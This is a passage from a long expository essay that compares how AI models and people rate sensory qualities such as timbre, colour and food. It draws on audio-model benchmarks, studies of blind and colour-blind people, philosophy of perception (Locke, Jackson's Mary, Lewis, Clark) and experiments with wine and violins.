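The best match came from MS-CLAP, the Microsoft model whose scores for how closely sounds fit timbre words had correlated with listeners' ratings at only 0.027. Tian and colleagues got this result by taking the average and spread of each feature in the model's middle layers, ignoring when the feature occurred in the note. The model's final output matched people less well. MS-CLAP therefore captures much of what makes two instruments sound alike, but it doesn't link those differences to the words listeners use.

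Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, an older, hand-designed way to describe a sound's spectrum compactly, matched people better than many trained networks. A network trained on people's judgements of distorted speech did poorly, so learning from human ratings of one kind of sound doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

*Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* is the clearest test of whether the sound contains the information needed to predict people's ratings. It uses Reymore's 20 scales. The researchers passed about 11 hours of single notes from 31 instruments through LAION's CLAP model, which they left unchanged, and trained one small layer to turn its output into a rating on each scale. They trained the layer on 30 instruments and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had left out each instrument once.

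| Method | Correlation with musicians' average ratings |
|---|---|
| Closeness of CLAP's recording and word, no training on ratings | 0.101 |
| CLAP with one layer trained on ratings | 0.663 |
| An individual musician's ratings | 0.698 |

The first two rows used the same recordings and the same CLAP model, so the trained layer had no additional sound information. It learned which parts of CLAP's output go with "woody" or "percussive" in musicians' ratings. The simplest version, a weighted sum of CLAP's features, predicted ratings of new instruments better than versions with extra layers, so the useful information was already easy to extract.

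The jump from 0.101 to 0.663 overstates how much the layer learned about sound. The correlation pools 620 pairs of numbers, one for each combination of 20 scales and 31 instruments. If musicians generally give higher scores on some scales than on others, the layer can learn those averages and raise its correlation without using the recording. The recording must have contributed something, because the same training on the output of two other audio networks reached only 0.58.

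The ratings also came from musicians who had imagined a typical sound for each instrument, so every viola note in the training data, low or high, had the same 20 target scores. Leaving out the viola still leaves the violin and cello, so the layer could also do well by giving a new instrument roughly the scores of its closest relatives. And 0.698 comes from individual musicians, so it isn't the human ceiling.

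Two notes from a program that generates instrument sounds suggest that the layer does respond to the sound itself. A generated wood block rang on instead of dying away at once, and the layer scored it 0.32 for "percussive" on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.93 from musicians. A generated cello note that sounded plucked instead of bowed scored 0.66 for "resonant, vibrant", compared with 0.87 from musicians.

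This fits the idea that sensory input has to be paired with labels to help. It also gives some support to the view that ratings don't accurately reflect what a model has learned, since a little training on human ratings brought out information that CLAP already had. But the layer needed recordings as input, so the result doesn't show that a text-trained model could do the same.

### Chat models that accept recordings

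Chat models can now answer questions about a recording that a user supplies. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 36 such systems 2,400 two-choice questions about 12 properties of sound. Half the questions asked about one clip, such as whether its pitch was high or low, and half asked for a comparison of two clips. The researchers made the differences large enough that people should hear them easily. The systems' scores on four of the properties are below. Guessing would give 50%.

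| | Pitch | Brightness | Loudness | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 87% | 88% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 79% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 71% | 73% | 52% | 46% |

Over all 12 properties, people averaged 91% and Qwen3-Omni, the best system, averaged 72%. About half the systems scored close to chance. The human figures come from only three listeners, but the gap is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

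People generally found it easier to compare two clips than to judge one, but the systems did not consistently do better when comparing. On timbre, Moonshot's Kimi-Audio scored 68% when judging one clip and 49% when comparing two. This difference between people and systems matters for ratings because a listener who has heard all 24 notes, as Reymore and colleagues' listeners had, can judge each one against the others.

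Sun and colleagues then looked for the point at which the systems lose the information. Most such systems pass a recording through an audio network, whose output goes to a language model. For eight systems, they trained a small classifier on the audio network's output alone. Each classifier averaged at least 60%, while most of the complete systems stayed near 50%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the language model often fails to use information in the audio network's output. This holds for brightness, on which the classifiers typically scored above 60%. It is less convincing for timbre, since many classifiers scored below 60% when judging a single clip. It also doesn't fit Qwen3-Omni, whose complete system did at least as well as its classifier.

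Models also differ in how well they perceive music. *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) compared four models with 200 people on ten music perception tasks. Google's Gemini Pro could do the basic tasks, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 did little or no better than guessing. All three accept sound, so that ability doesn't guarantee that a model perceives music well.

Even a system that registers a recording accurately may not respond to it as a person does. When tones at 200, 300 and 400 hertz play together, most listeners hear a pitch of 100 hertz, although the recording contains no such frequency. Kim, Hong and Lee tested ten models on this and nine other illusions in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), and compared the models' answers with those of 20 listeners who have absolute pitch.

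Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the listeners 26% of the time on illusions that arise from the physics of sound or from the ear, and otherwise mostly reported what was physically in the recording. On illusions that also depend on musical or linguistic expectations, it agreed 71% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that models learn those expectations from language. The 71% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always gave the most common answer would have agreed 74% of the time.

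The physical illusions suggest that a model could measure a note's spectrum perfectly and still rate its timbre differently from a human listener. The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Kim and colleagues rephrased the prompts, Qwen2-Audio's agreement with people on the physical illusions fell from 23% to zero, although its hearing had not changed.

### Rating food from a photograph

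A model may also get input from one sense and have to rate others. For *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) asked 8,382 people to rate the likely taste, smell, texture and sound of the food in 2,987 restaurant photographs, with about 22 people rating each photograph. Nobody ate the food, so people and models had the same pictures to work from, but the people could also draw on years of eating.

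Ishraq and colleagues then asked several models for the same four ratings and compared them with people's averages on 438 photographs. They also trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on the ratings of other photographs. The table shows the correlations for this trained version, the original Gemma and the best of the other models.

| Model | Taste | Smell | Texture | Sound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
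| Gemma 3 27B, trained on ratings | 0.398 | 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.290 | 0.372 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.312 | 0.158 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.246 |

Noise in the human ratings can't account for scores this low. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with reliabilities from 0.10 for sound to 0.19 for smell, but the averaged ratings had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.83. The square roots of the averages' reliabilities give the highest scores the noise allows, about 0.84 for sound and 0.90 or more for the other three. Even the trained model scored less than half of those limits.

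Training on ratings gave Gemma no new sense, but it roughly doubled the model's correlations for taste, smell and texture. The correlation for sound barely rose. The real gain may be smaller, because in a separate comparison of training methods, *FoodSense* reports the trained model's average correlation as 0.297 rather than 0.372.

The scale probably caused some of the mismatch. People rated each sense from "very bad" to "very good", so a 5 for sound meant that the food would sound good. The prompt for the models asked for a score out of 5 without those labels, so a model could easily rate strength instead. People gave a plate of steak and rice an average of 4.1 for sound. The trained model gave it 2.5, with the explanation that the dish would be fairly quiet, which is a reasonable score if the scale measures strength.

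## What people know about a sense they have never had

People born blind or deaf also have to learn about some qualities from what others say. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the philosopher John Locke tells of a studious blind man who consulted his books and friends about light and colour, then boasted that he understood scarlet. When a friend asked what it was, he replied that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

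Locke concluded that nobody can learn the name of a "simple idea" from a definition. Simple ideas are experiences with no parts, such as a colour or a taste, and he thought people could get them only by perceiving the thing itself. Words can teach complex ideas, but only to someone who already has the simple ideas that make them up. On this view, a blind man can learn a statue's shape from a description because he has felt shapes, but he can't learn its colour. A text-trained model would be worse off, in the same position as Harnad's reader with a Chinese dictionary, because it has no simple ideas to start from.

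If Locke was right, people born blind should know much more about the shapes of things they have never touched than about the colours of those things, and what they say about colour should mostly be repeated phrases. Studies of blind people support the first prediction and mostly contradict the second.

### Animals

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people in the laboratory and 35 more online. The laboratory participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures, as in representational similarity analysis.

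Kim and colleagues also measured how easily sighted people could put each quality into words. After sorting, the participants labelled their piles, and the researchers calculated the chance that two labels drawn at random for an animal would be the same. If nine of ten people label the swan's pile "white" and one labels it "pale", 72 of the 90 ordered pairs of labels match, so the chance is 0.8.

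| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individual with sighted group | Blind individual with sighted group | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed closely on the animals' shape and texture, although most of the blind participants had probably never touched most of the animals. They agreed much less on colour. Sighted participants made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, while the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. The blind participants also agreed little with each other about colour, as an individual's sorting correlated at only 0.18 with that of the other blind participants.

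Blind people also knew less about individual animals than about broad groups. When participants ranked animals by size, 15 of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people placed elephants above rhinos. But only the sighted group consistently judged giraffes taller than elephants.

### Recall and inference

Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings without hearing anyone describe a robin. The argument rests on the results for colour, which the table shows was the easiest quality to label and the one on which the groups agreed least. If blind people had learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should know most about the qualities that sighted people can easily put into words.

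The blind participants' mistakes are the best evidence that they inferred animals' appearance from other things they knew. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 45% said the same of rhinos, as one would expect if they reasoned that most land mammals are furry. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was more accurate than sight in one case. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind people correctly said that they have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

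People can't infer an animal's colour from what kind of animal it is, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but otherwise have little in common. When blind people sorted animals into piles by colour, their piles still correlated with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while sighted people's did not (0.03). Some of the blind participants apparently used the kind of animal to guess its colour because they had no better clue.

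However, the argument against learning from descriptions is weakened by its use of the label measure, which shows how easily people can name a colour when asked, not how often they mention it. The studies of bananas found that writers tend to leave out colours their readers already know, so blind people may hear little about the colours of common animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) similarly argued, after analysing collections of text, that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

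Statistics from text predict some of what blind people think about how animals look. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), a separate research group, reanalysed the animal data using word embeddings. The embeddings predicted judgements by both blind and sighted people, but they predicted colour judgements only for the blind group, and less well than shape judgements. Anceresi and colleagues read this as evidence that blind people rely more on language. Another possible explanation is that word embeddings are good at grouping animals by kind, such as birds with birds, and blind people's colour piles partly followed the same grouping.

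Locke's own explanation is also possible. Blind people have felt shapes and textures but have never seen colours, so they may learn more from words about shape and texture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully rule this out.

### Why things have the colours they do

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two other researchers asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of 54 natural and manufactured things. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did.

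The two groups agreed much more about how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, and that two books probably wouldn't. A strawberry's colour is natural and a stop sign's serves a purpose, while a publisher can make a book any colour.

Participants could have picked up some of these answers from conversation, so the researchers also asked about made-up objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants judged whether another object of the same kind would be the same colour. The blind and sighted groups gave nearly identical answers, and both expected colour to be most consistent in natural objects and in objects whose colour was useful.

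The two groups also gave similar reasons. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter said the colour makes the object easier to see. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), one blind participant thought polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat and stay warm. The fur is not black, but the reasoning is sensible because black surfaces do absorb heat. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that talking to people conveys this deeper understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colour.

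Locke thought a blind person could learn the colour word that goes with a marigold but understand nothing of what it means. The blind participants showed the reverse pattern. Half of them did not give the usual colour word for a banana, yet most understood a good deal about what colour is for.

### Blind people and GPT-4 on the same task

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a language model how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours served the purpose of only one object in each pair.

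The participants were 19 people born blind, 19 sighted people, and a reference group of another 40 sighted people. The model was a version of GPT-4 that accepts only text. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images.

| Comparison | Number of colours, all 60 objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
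| Sighted people with the sighted reference group | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with the sighted reference group | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The first column shows the average of individual participants' correlations, and the second shows the correlations of group averages, which contain less noise. Blind people came close to the sighted reference group, and GPT-4 was a little further away. Part of that difference may arise because an average of 40 people is less noisy than one model's answers.

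Blind people seem to have based their estimates on what each object is for. Another 20 people rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job, and their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind group's estimates and 0.84 with the sighted group's. When asked to explain their answers, sighted people mentioned books they owned, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention.

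The second column suggests that GPT-4 resembled blind people more than sighted people, which would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colour from language. But with only 30 pairs, the standard 95% intervals overlap (0.31 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.60, and -0.14 to 0.54 for the correlation of 0.23), so the difference could be due to chance. For at least one item, the number of colours in scrapbooking tape, GPT-4's estimate was also far from that of every group of people.

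The model's explanations are less informative than people's. Explaining its answer about instruction manuals, it wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never looked at one. People who say this are reporting a memory, and the model produced a likely continuation in their style.

### Which colours are alike

People born blind also know a lot about how colours relate to one another. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many of them can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that colours form a circle. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) starts from the finding that many blind people think of red as hot and blue as cold, much as sighted people do. Sighted people may have learned that red is hot from seeing glowing embers, but blind people could only have learned it from language.

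People can know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, the language models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested were much better at rating words than at listing their properties.

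*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people with red-green colour blindness arranged colours by similarity. They used three dimensions when given colour names (red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light), but only the last two when given coloured patches.

These people's answers about colour names were closer to other people's than their answers about what they saw, so their answers about names must have come partly from how others talk. A researcher who had only the answers about names would not have learned that they see colour differently.

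Jonauskaite and colleagues asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 men with ordinary colour vision, nearly all fluent French speakers living in Switzerland, which of 20 emotions they associated with each of 12 colours and how intense each emotion was. About half the men read the colours' names and the rest saw patches. The colour-blind men's associations correlated with the other men's at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches, and the severity of a man's colour blindness made no difference. The only sign that vision mattered was that names and patches produced more similar answers among the men with ordinary colour vision.

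Colour-blind men do see colours, and the patches were the clearest examples of each, so many of the men could presumably tell which patch was red and answer from what they knew about red. The study is good evidence that people can report these associations without seeing colours as others do, but weaker evidence that the men felt the same emotions when they looked at the patches. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that GPT-4's ratings of how well colours go with concepts also correlate strongly with people's.

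### Deaf people and sound

There is less evidence about sound. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which deaf people who had grown up with American Sign Language felt sounds as vibrations and described them. They described 95% of the sounds and answered "I don't know" for the rest. Some used a standard sign, such as the one for "loud", some named what had made the sound, and some depicted it with the shape and movement of their hands.

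The 95% is the share of sounds that people described, so it doesn't measure how accurate the descriptions were. The participants could also feel vibration, which carries a good deal of information about rhythm and strength but probably less about whether a note is nasal. The study therefore can't show how deaf people would judge the sound of an oboe from its name alone, as the chatbot had to.

Young children who lack a sense do seem to learn words about it more slowly. Campbell and colleagues used parents' reports of the words their children say to compare 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". Deaf children who signed were also less likely than hearing children to produce signs about hearing. Toddlers may understand words they don't yet say, but the results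 suggest that people take longer to learn such words from language alone, and blind adults have had decades to learn them.

### How far the comparison with models holds

Blind people's knowledge of colour is limited evidence of what text-trained models can learn. Both learn about colour without seeing it, but blind people have other senses to draw on. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that blind people can map many visual words onto those senses. For example, blind and sighted people give very similar judgements about which verbs of light and looking are alike, but blind people could make some of these judgements by analogy with sound. "Blaze" differs from "twinkle" mainly in intensity and "glow" from "flicker" in steadiness, and sounds vary in both ways too.

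Blind people may associate seeing with their hands. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) had 25 people who lost their sight by the age of four and 25 sighted people memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar", with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Hand position affected only the blind group's memory for these phrases. Blind participants remembered them better with their hands behind their backs, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The explanation for this result is unsettled.

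Ostarek and Bottini consider colour the best test, because people perceive it only through sight. Even so, blind people can compare colours to things they know through other senses. Wang and Chuo (2026), in *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, gave six visually impaired young people things to touch, smell and hear for each of nine colours. Some of the participants could perceive a little light. For red, the researchers chose an apple and a fire engine's siren, which is similar to the trumpet sound that Locke's blind man compared to scarlet. The participants' words for red included "sweet", "crisp" and "emergency". Because the researchers picked the pairings, the study can't show which ones blind people would make by themselves, but it does show the kinds of comparisons their other senses make possible.

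Locke treated the blind man's comparison of scarlet to a trumpet as a failure, but to make it the man had to know that both are striking, and he knew this about trumpets from hearing them. A text-trained model can produce the same comparison, or repeat Locke's, without having seen scarlet or heard a trumpet. A blind person can also ask a friend what they mean and learn from the answer, as the man in the story presumably did.

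Language models encounter far more words than a person does, so they need to infer less. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 30 years, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives the usual colours even for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink), while blind people often disagree with sighted people about the colours of much more familiar animals.

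On the evidence so far, blind people are good at explaining colour but worse at recalling particular colours. Large language models recall colours very well, but it is unclear whether they reason about them as people do. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 worked out that a fairy tale book has many colours from the book's purpose or learned it from descriptions of such books. A model and a blind person could both match sighted people's ratings, but for different reasons.

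People born blind have never seen colour, but on several tasks their answers about it closely match those of sighted people. So even people can give matching answers about a quality they have never experienced.

### Mary and the missing fact

Philosophers disagree about what blind people lack if they can answer so many questions correctly. The most famous argument comes from Frank Jackson's 1982 paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Jackson imagines a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She studies vision from black-and-white books and television until she knows every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

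Jackson thought it obvious that Mary would learn what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts. If she learned a new fact, it wasn't a physical one, so physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, must be false. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. Jackson later accepted physicalism, but the argument still has defenders.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagines her captors trying to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. Mary isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how yellow and blue affect her nervous system and can tell from her own reactions which colour she is looking at. Dennett thought that people find Jackson's conclusion obvious only because they can't imagine knowing every physical fact, and instead imagine someone who knows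 a great deal.

Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, could work out how similar people would rate red and orange, or how bright they would call a lemon, because those ratings are public facts with physical causes. Perfect ratings from her would therefore be strong evidence that she understands how people respond to colour, but no evidence that she has seen it. If Jackson was right in 1982, the ratings would leave out a fact, namely what it is like to see colour. If Dennett is right, anyone who knew enough to produce them all would be missing nothing. A language model, however, knows far less than Mary and gets much of what it knows from people's casual descriptions.

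### Gaining an ability

The American philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something when she sees red, but argued in the 1980s that she gains abilities rather than knowledge of a new fact. She can now recognise red when she sees it again, remember it and imagine it. Learning to ride a bicycle is similar, since a person can know every fact about balance and steering and still need practice to gain the ability to ride.

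Lewis held that experience is the usual way to get these abilities but not the only possible one. In principle, a surgeon could rearrange someone's brain so that they could recognise and imagine a taste they had never had. The claim that lessons can't teach what an experience is like is therefore about how people learn, and it might not hold for a different kind of learner.

The philosopher Earl Conee objected that a person can know what an experience is like without any of these abilities. Someone with no visual imagination knows what red looks like while staring at a red tomato. People also remember colours much less precisely than they see them, so a person looking at a shade can see exactly what it is like but may be unable to pick it out from similar shades a minute later.

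If Lewis and Nemirow are right, researchers can test models for the relevant abilities one at a time, which makes the question about models more practical than it is on Jackson's view. Ratings that match people's would show that a model has one of these abilities, predicting what people will say about a quality from its name, but not that it can recognise the quality, which requires an actual colour or sound. A person can also make the prediction by picturing a colour or imagining a note, and according to grounded cognition people usually do. But the colour-blind men's answers show that people can predict well without relying on what they see, so good ratings are weak evidence of imagining.

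A system can also have one of these abilities without another. MS-CLAP was good at telling which instruments sound alike but poor at matching them to words. ChatGPT did fairly well on some of the words but could not have recognised a single note. On the ability view, each had only part of what a listener gains from hearing an oboe, including something the other lacked.

### A quality as a place among others

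A third position, the structural view, gives matching ratings more weight. It holds that being red consists of having certain relations to other colours. Red is the colour that is closer to orange than to yellow, opposite green, darker than pink, and so on for every other shade. The philosopher Austen Clark developed a version of this view in *Sensory Qualities* (1993), and David Rosenthal calls his version quality-space theory.

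The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined someone who had seen every shade of blue except one. He thought that if the shades were laid out from darkest to lightest, the person would notice a gap and could supply the missing shade from imagination. If so, a shade's position among the others would alone be enough to identify it, although Hume's subject had the advantage of having seen the neighbouring shades.

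If the structural view is right, people born blind who know the colour wheel know part of what red is, and so does a language model whose similarity ratings form the same wheel. The match between the model's ratings and the wheel would then be evidence of understanding in a stronger sense than it is for Mary, because the relations between colours are part of what colours are, not just facts about how people respond to them.

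Locke also raised an objection to this. He wondered whether a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa, without either finding out. If someone's colours were swapped in a way that preserved every relation between them, the structure would be the same but the experience would be different. The square of seasons from the section on text shows how this could happen. Swapping summer and winter leaves all the distances unchanged, so you can't tell from the distances which corner is summer.

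Defenders of the structural view reply that the real colour space isn't symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping the two would change how each compares with white and black. With a full enough set of relations, there might then be only one way to match them to colours. But rating studies cover only a small share of these relations. Marjieh and colleagues used 14 colours, while people can tell apart at least hundreds of thousands.

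Brain scans also provide evidence that people can know the same relations between colours without having the same experience of them. Dutriaux and Bottini describe two studies in which activity in the part of the visual cortex that handles colour reflected how similar colours are, but only in sighted people. In blind people, only areas associated with abstract knowledge reflected these similarities. Brain scans can't show which activity matters for experience, but a person can evidently hold the same relations as a memory of colours or as knowledge about them.

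Rosenthal's version deals with this by building the structure from what a creature can tell apart when presented with it, not from what the creature says about the names. On this account, a text-trained model has no quality space, however good its ratings are, because it is never presented with colours or sounds. MS-CLAP would be a better candidate than ChatGPT because it processes recordings. Even if MS-CLAP qualified, it would remain open whether it has experiences, because Rosenthal holds that a creature can have mental qualities without being conscious of them.

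## How to tell learned convention from perception

People born blind can give the same answers about colour as sighted people, so a text-trained model that rates sounds as listeners do doesn't thereby show that it has anything like hearing. It could have learned conventional ways of describing sounds, which anyone can pick up from what others say. But human ratings also reflect convention as well as perception, because people who hear a note or smell a wine draw on what others have said about it. How to interpret a model's agreement with human ratings therefore depends partly on how much those ratings reflect convention.

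### Knowledge of the instrument

Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams (2016), in *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, had 24 musicians rate how different two notes sounded, from 1 (identical) to 9 (very dissimilar). The notes came from 14 instruments, all at the same pitch and half a second long. The researchers then tried to predict the average ratings with a statistical model. The model used 34 acoustic measurements of each recording, such as how quickly the note starts, and four facts about each pair of instruments: whether they belong to the same family, whether both make a sustained sound, whether both are played the same way (blown, bowed, struck or plucked), and whether the same kind of thing vibrates in both (a string, a column of air or a bar).

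| Information used | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| 34 acoustic measurements | 79% |
| Four facts about the instruments | about 70% |
| Both | 88% |

The four facts do nearly as well as the measurements because instruments that work alike usually sound alike, so the step from 79% to 88% is a better estimate of what knowledge adds. Using the measurements alone, the model overestimated how different the musicians would find a marimba and a vibraphone, which match on all four facts. It underestimated the difference between a harp and a trumpet, which match on none. Some of the gain could come from something audible that the measurements miss, but Siedenburg and colleagues think this unlikely because the facts are so crude.

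A text-trained model can learn all four facts. If it weighted them as the statistical model did, its ratings would correlate with the musicians' at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70) without any access to sound. That figure is probably too high, because the weights came from the musicians' own ratings and 14 of the 105 pairs were a note paired with itself. But GPT-3.5 reached only 0.42 when Marjieh and colleagues asked it how similar other instruments were, so it may not have made full use even of the facts it had.

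Knowledge may also help explain why people judge imagined instruments much as they judge heard ones. Halpern, Zatorre and colleagues (2004), in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Perceived and Imagined Musical Timbre*, found a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of judgements. Brain scans showed that imagining activated some of the areas that process sound, though less strongly than hearing did, which suggests that people partly replayed the sounds in their minds. But Siedenburg and colleagues point out that participants saw the instruments' names in both conditions. The correlation alone can't rule out that participants compared what they knew about the instruments each time.

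### White wine dyed red

In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) found that a visible cue can largely determine how people describe a smell. They first analysed about 15,000 tasting notes by wine professionals, who mostly compared the smell of red wines to red or dark things and the smell of white wines to pale or yellow ones. In one set of 3,000 French notes, all mentions of "honey" and "lemon" belonged to the vocabulary of white wine, while about 84% of mentions of "cherry" belonged to that of red.

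In one experiment, 54 students of wine science compared a white and a red Bordeaux. Each student listed smells and marked which wine had more of each. A week later, the students went through their own lists again with two glasses of the same white wine, one of them dyed red with a grape pigment. They mostly gave the red-wine words to the dyed wine and stopped using the white-wine words for it.

To check that the dye had no smell, Morrot and colleagues had asked fifty other people to pick the odd one out of three opaque glasses. The tasters succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, which the researchers took as no better than guessing. But guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and would produce 120 or more in under 1% of such tests, so some of them may have noticed a slight difference. A slight difference can't easily explain why a white wine should smell of red fruit. A bigger concern is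 that the students had to say which glass had more of each smell, and when two glasses smell almost the same, colour is the only obvious thing to go by.

Other evidence suggests that the colour-matched words also describe real differences. Ballester, Abdi and Langlois (2009), in *The odor of colors*, served 18 wines in dark glasses and asked people to sort them by smell into red, white and rosé. Experts and novices did equally well, identifying the reds and whites but not the rosés. A trained panel describing the same wines compared the whites to yellow or orange things and the reds to dark ones. The panel presumably couldn't see the colours either, in which case the words for red wine partly follow its smell.

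A language model that reads "red Bordeaux" and answers "cherry" is doing much the same thing as the students who described a white wine dyed red as if it were red wine. Its answers would match theirs well, although the students were wrong about what was in the glass.

### Old violins behind a screen

Listening tests contradict what people have long said and written about violins. Many musicians believe that old Italian violins, especially Antonio Stradivari's, carry better in a concert hall than new ones, even though they seem quieter to the player.

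Claudia Fritz, a researcher in musical acoustics, asked 21 experienced violinists to compare old Italian and new violins without knowing which was which. They liked a new violin best and a Stradivari least. In another test, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), ten soloists tried 12 instruments, and six chose a new one to replace their own on a hypothetical concert tour. The soloists did no better than chance at telling old from new.

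Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, repeated the comparison with audiences of 55 people near Paris and 82 in New York. Soloists wearing darkened welders' goggles played behind a screen that let the sound through. Each of three new violins was compared with each of three Stradivaris, and listeners marked on a line which of the two carried better. The new violins were rated as carrying better, by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Paris and by 0.27 in New York, where the listeners also preferred them. In Paris, 39 listeners guessed whether each of seven other violins was old or new, and 122 of their 273 guesses (44.7%) were right.

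The Paris soloists' ratings may reflect a written belief. Four of them had picked the same Stradivari as their favourite in an earlier blind session. On average they rated it 9.4 for how well it would carry and 7.5 for how loud it seemed to them, but listeners in the hall judged that it carried about as well as two violins that soloists had often rejected. Fritz and colleagues suggest that some players overestimated how well the violins they liked would carry because they believed that quiet instruments can carry well. Four players are too few to confirm this explanation.

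The finding about Stradivaris is also open to dispute. The tests used only a few instruments, and in New York the researchers chose the new violins from 15 candidates but had to use whichever Stradivaris they could get. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that listeners have favoured Stradivaris in blind tests with recordings, where they can switch back and forth between violins. It criticises live tests because listeners forget the first violin while hearing the second, and because nobody matches the loudness. The blind tests by Fritz and colleagues also don't measure how much a famous name adds, because that would require people to rate the same violins with the names visible.

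### Items on which books and listeners disagree

If listeners rate the cello as deep and books describe it that way, a model that gives the same rating could have learned it from the books. Items that listeners and books describe differently are more useful, because the model's rating can't match both.

Reymore and colleagues compared their listeners' ratings with the words that orchestration books use for each instrument, which Zachary Wallmark had analysed in 2019. The two sometimes agreed. Books often call the flute "sweet" and "breathy", and listeners gave its middle register the highest scores of any sound for both. "Nasal" is among the books' main words for the trombone, and listeners rated its low note the most nasal. But for the oboe, trumpet and violin, none of the books' ten most common words appeared in the listeners' results.

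The books may still be right about how an oboe sounds. The comparison seems to depend on which sound was rated highest on each scale, so listeners could have found the oboe nasal but the trombone more so. Wallmark also counted words for whole instruments, while the listeners rated single notes in three registers. Reymore and colleagues suggest that musical training could matter too, since professionals write the books. Musicians and nonmusicians in their study gave very similar ratings, which counts against this, but nearly all of those musicians were amateurs.

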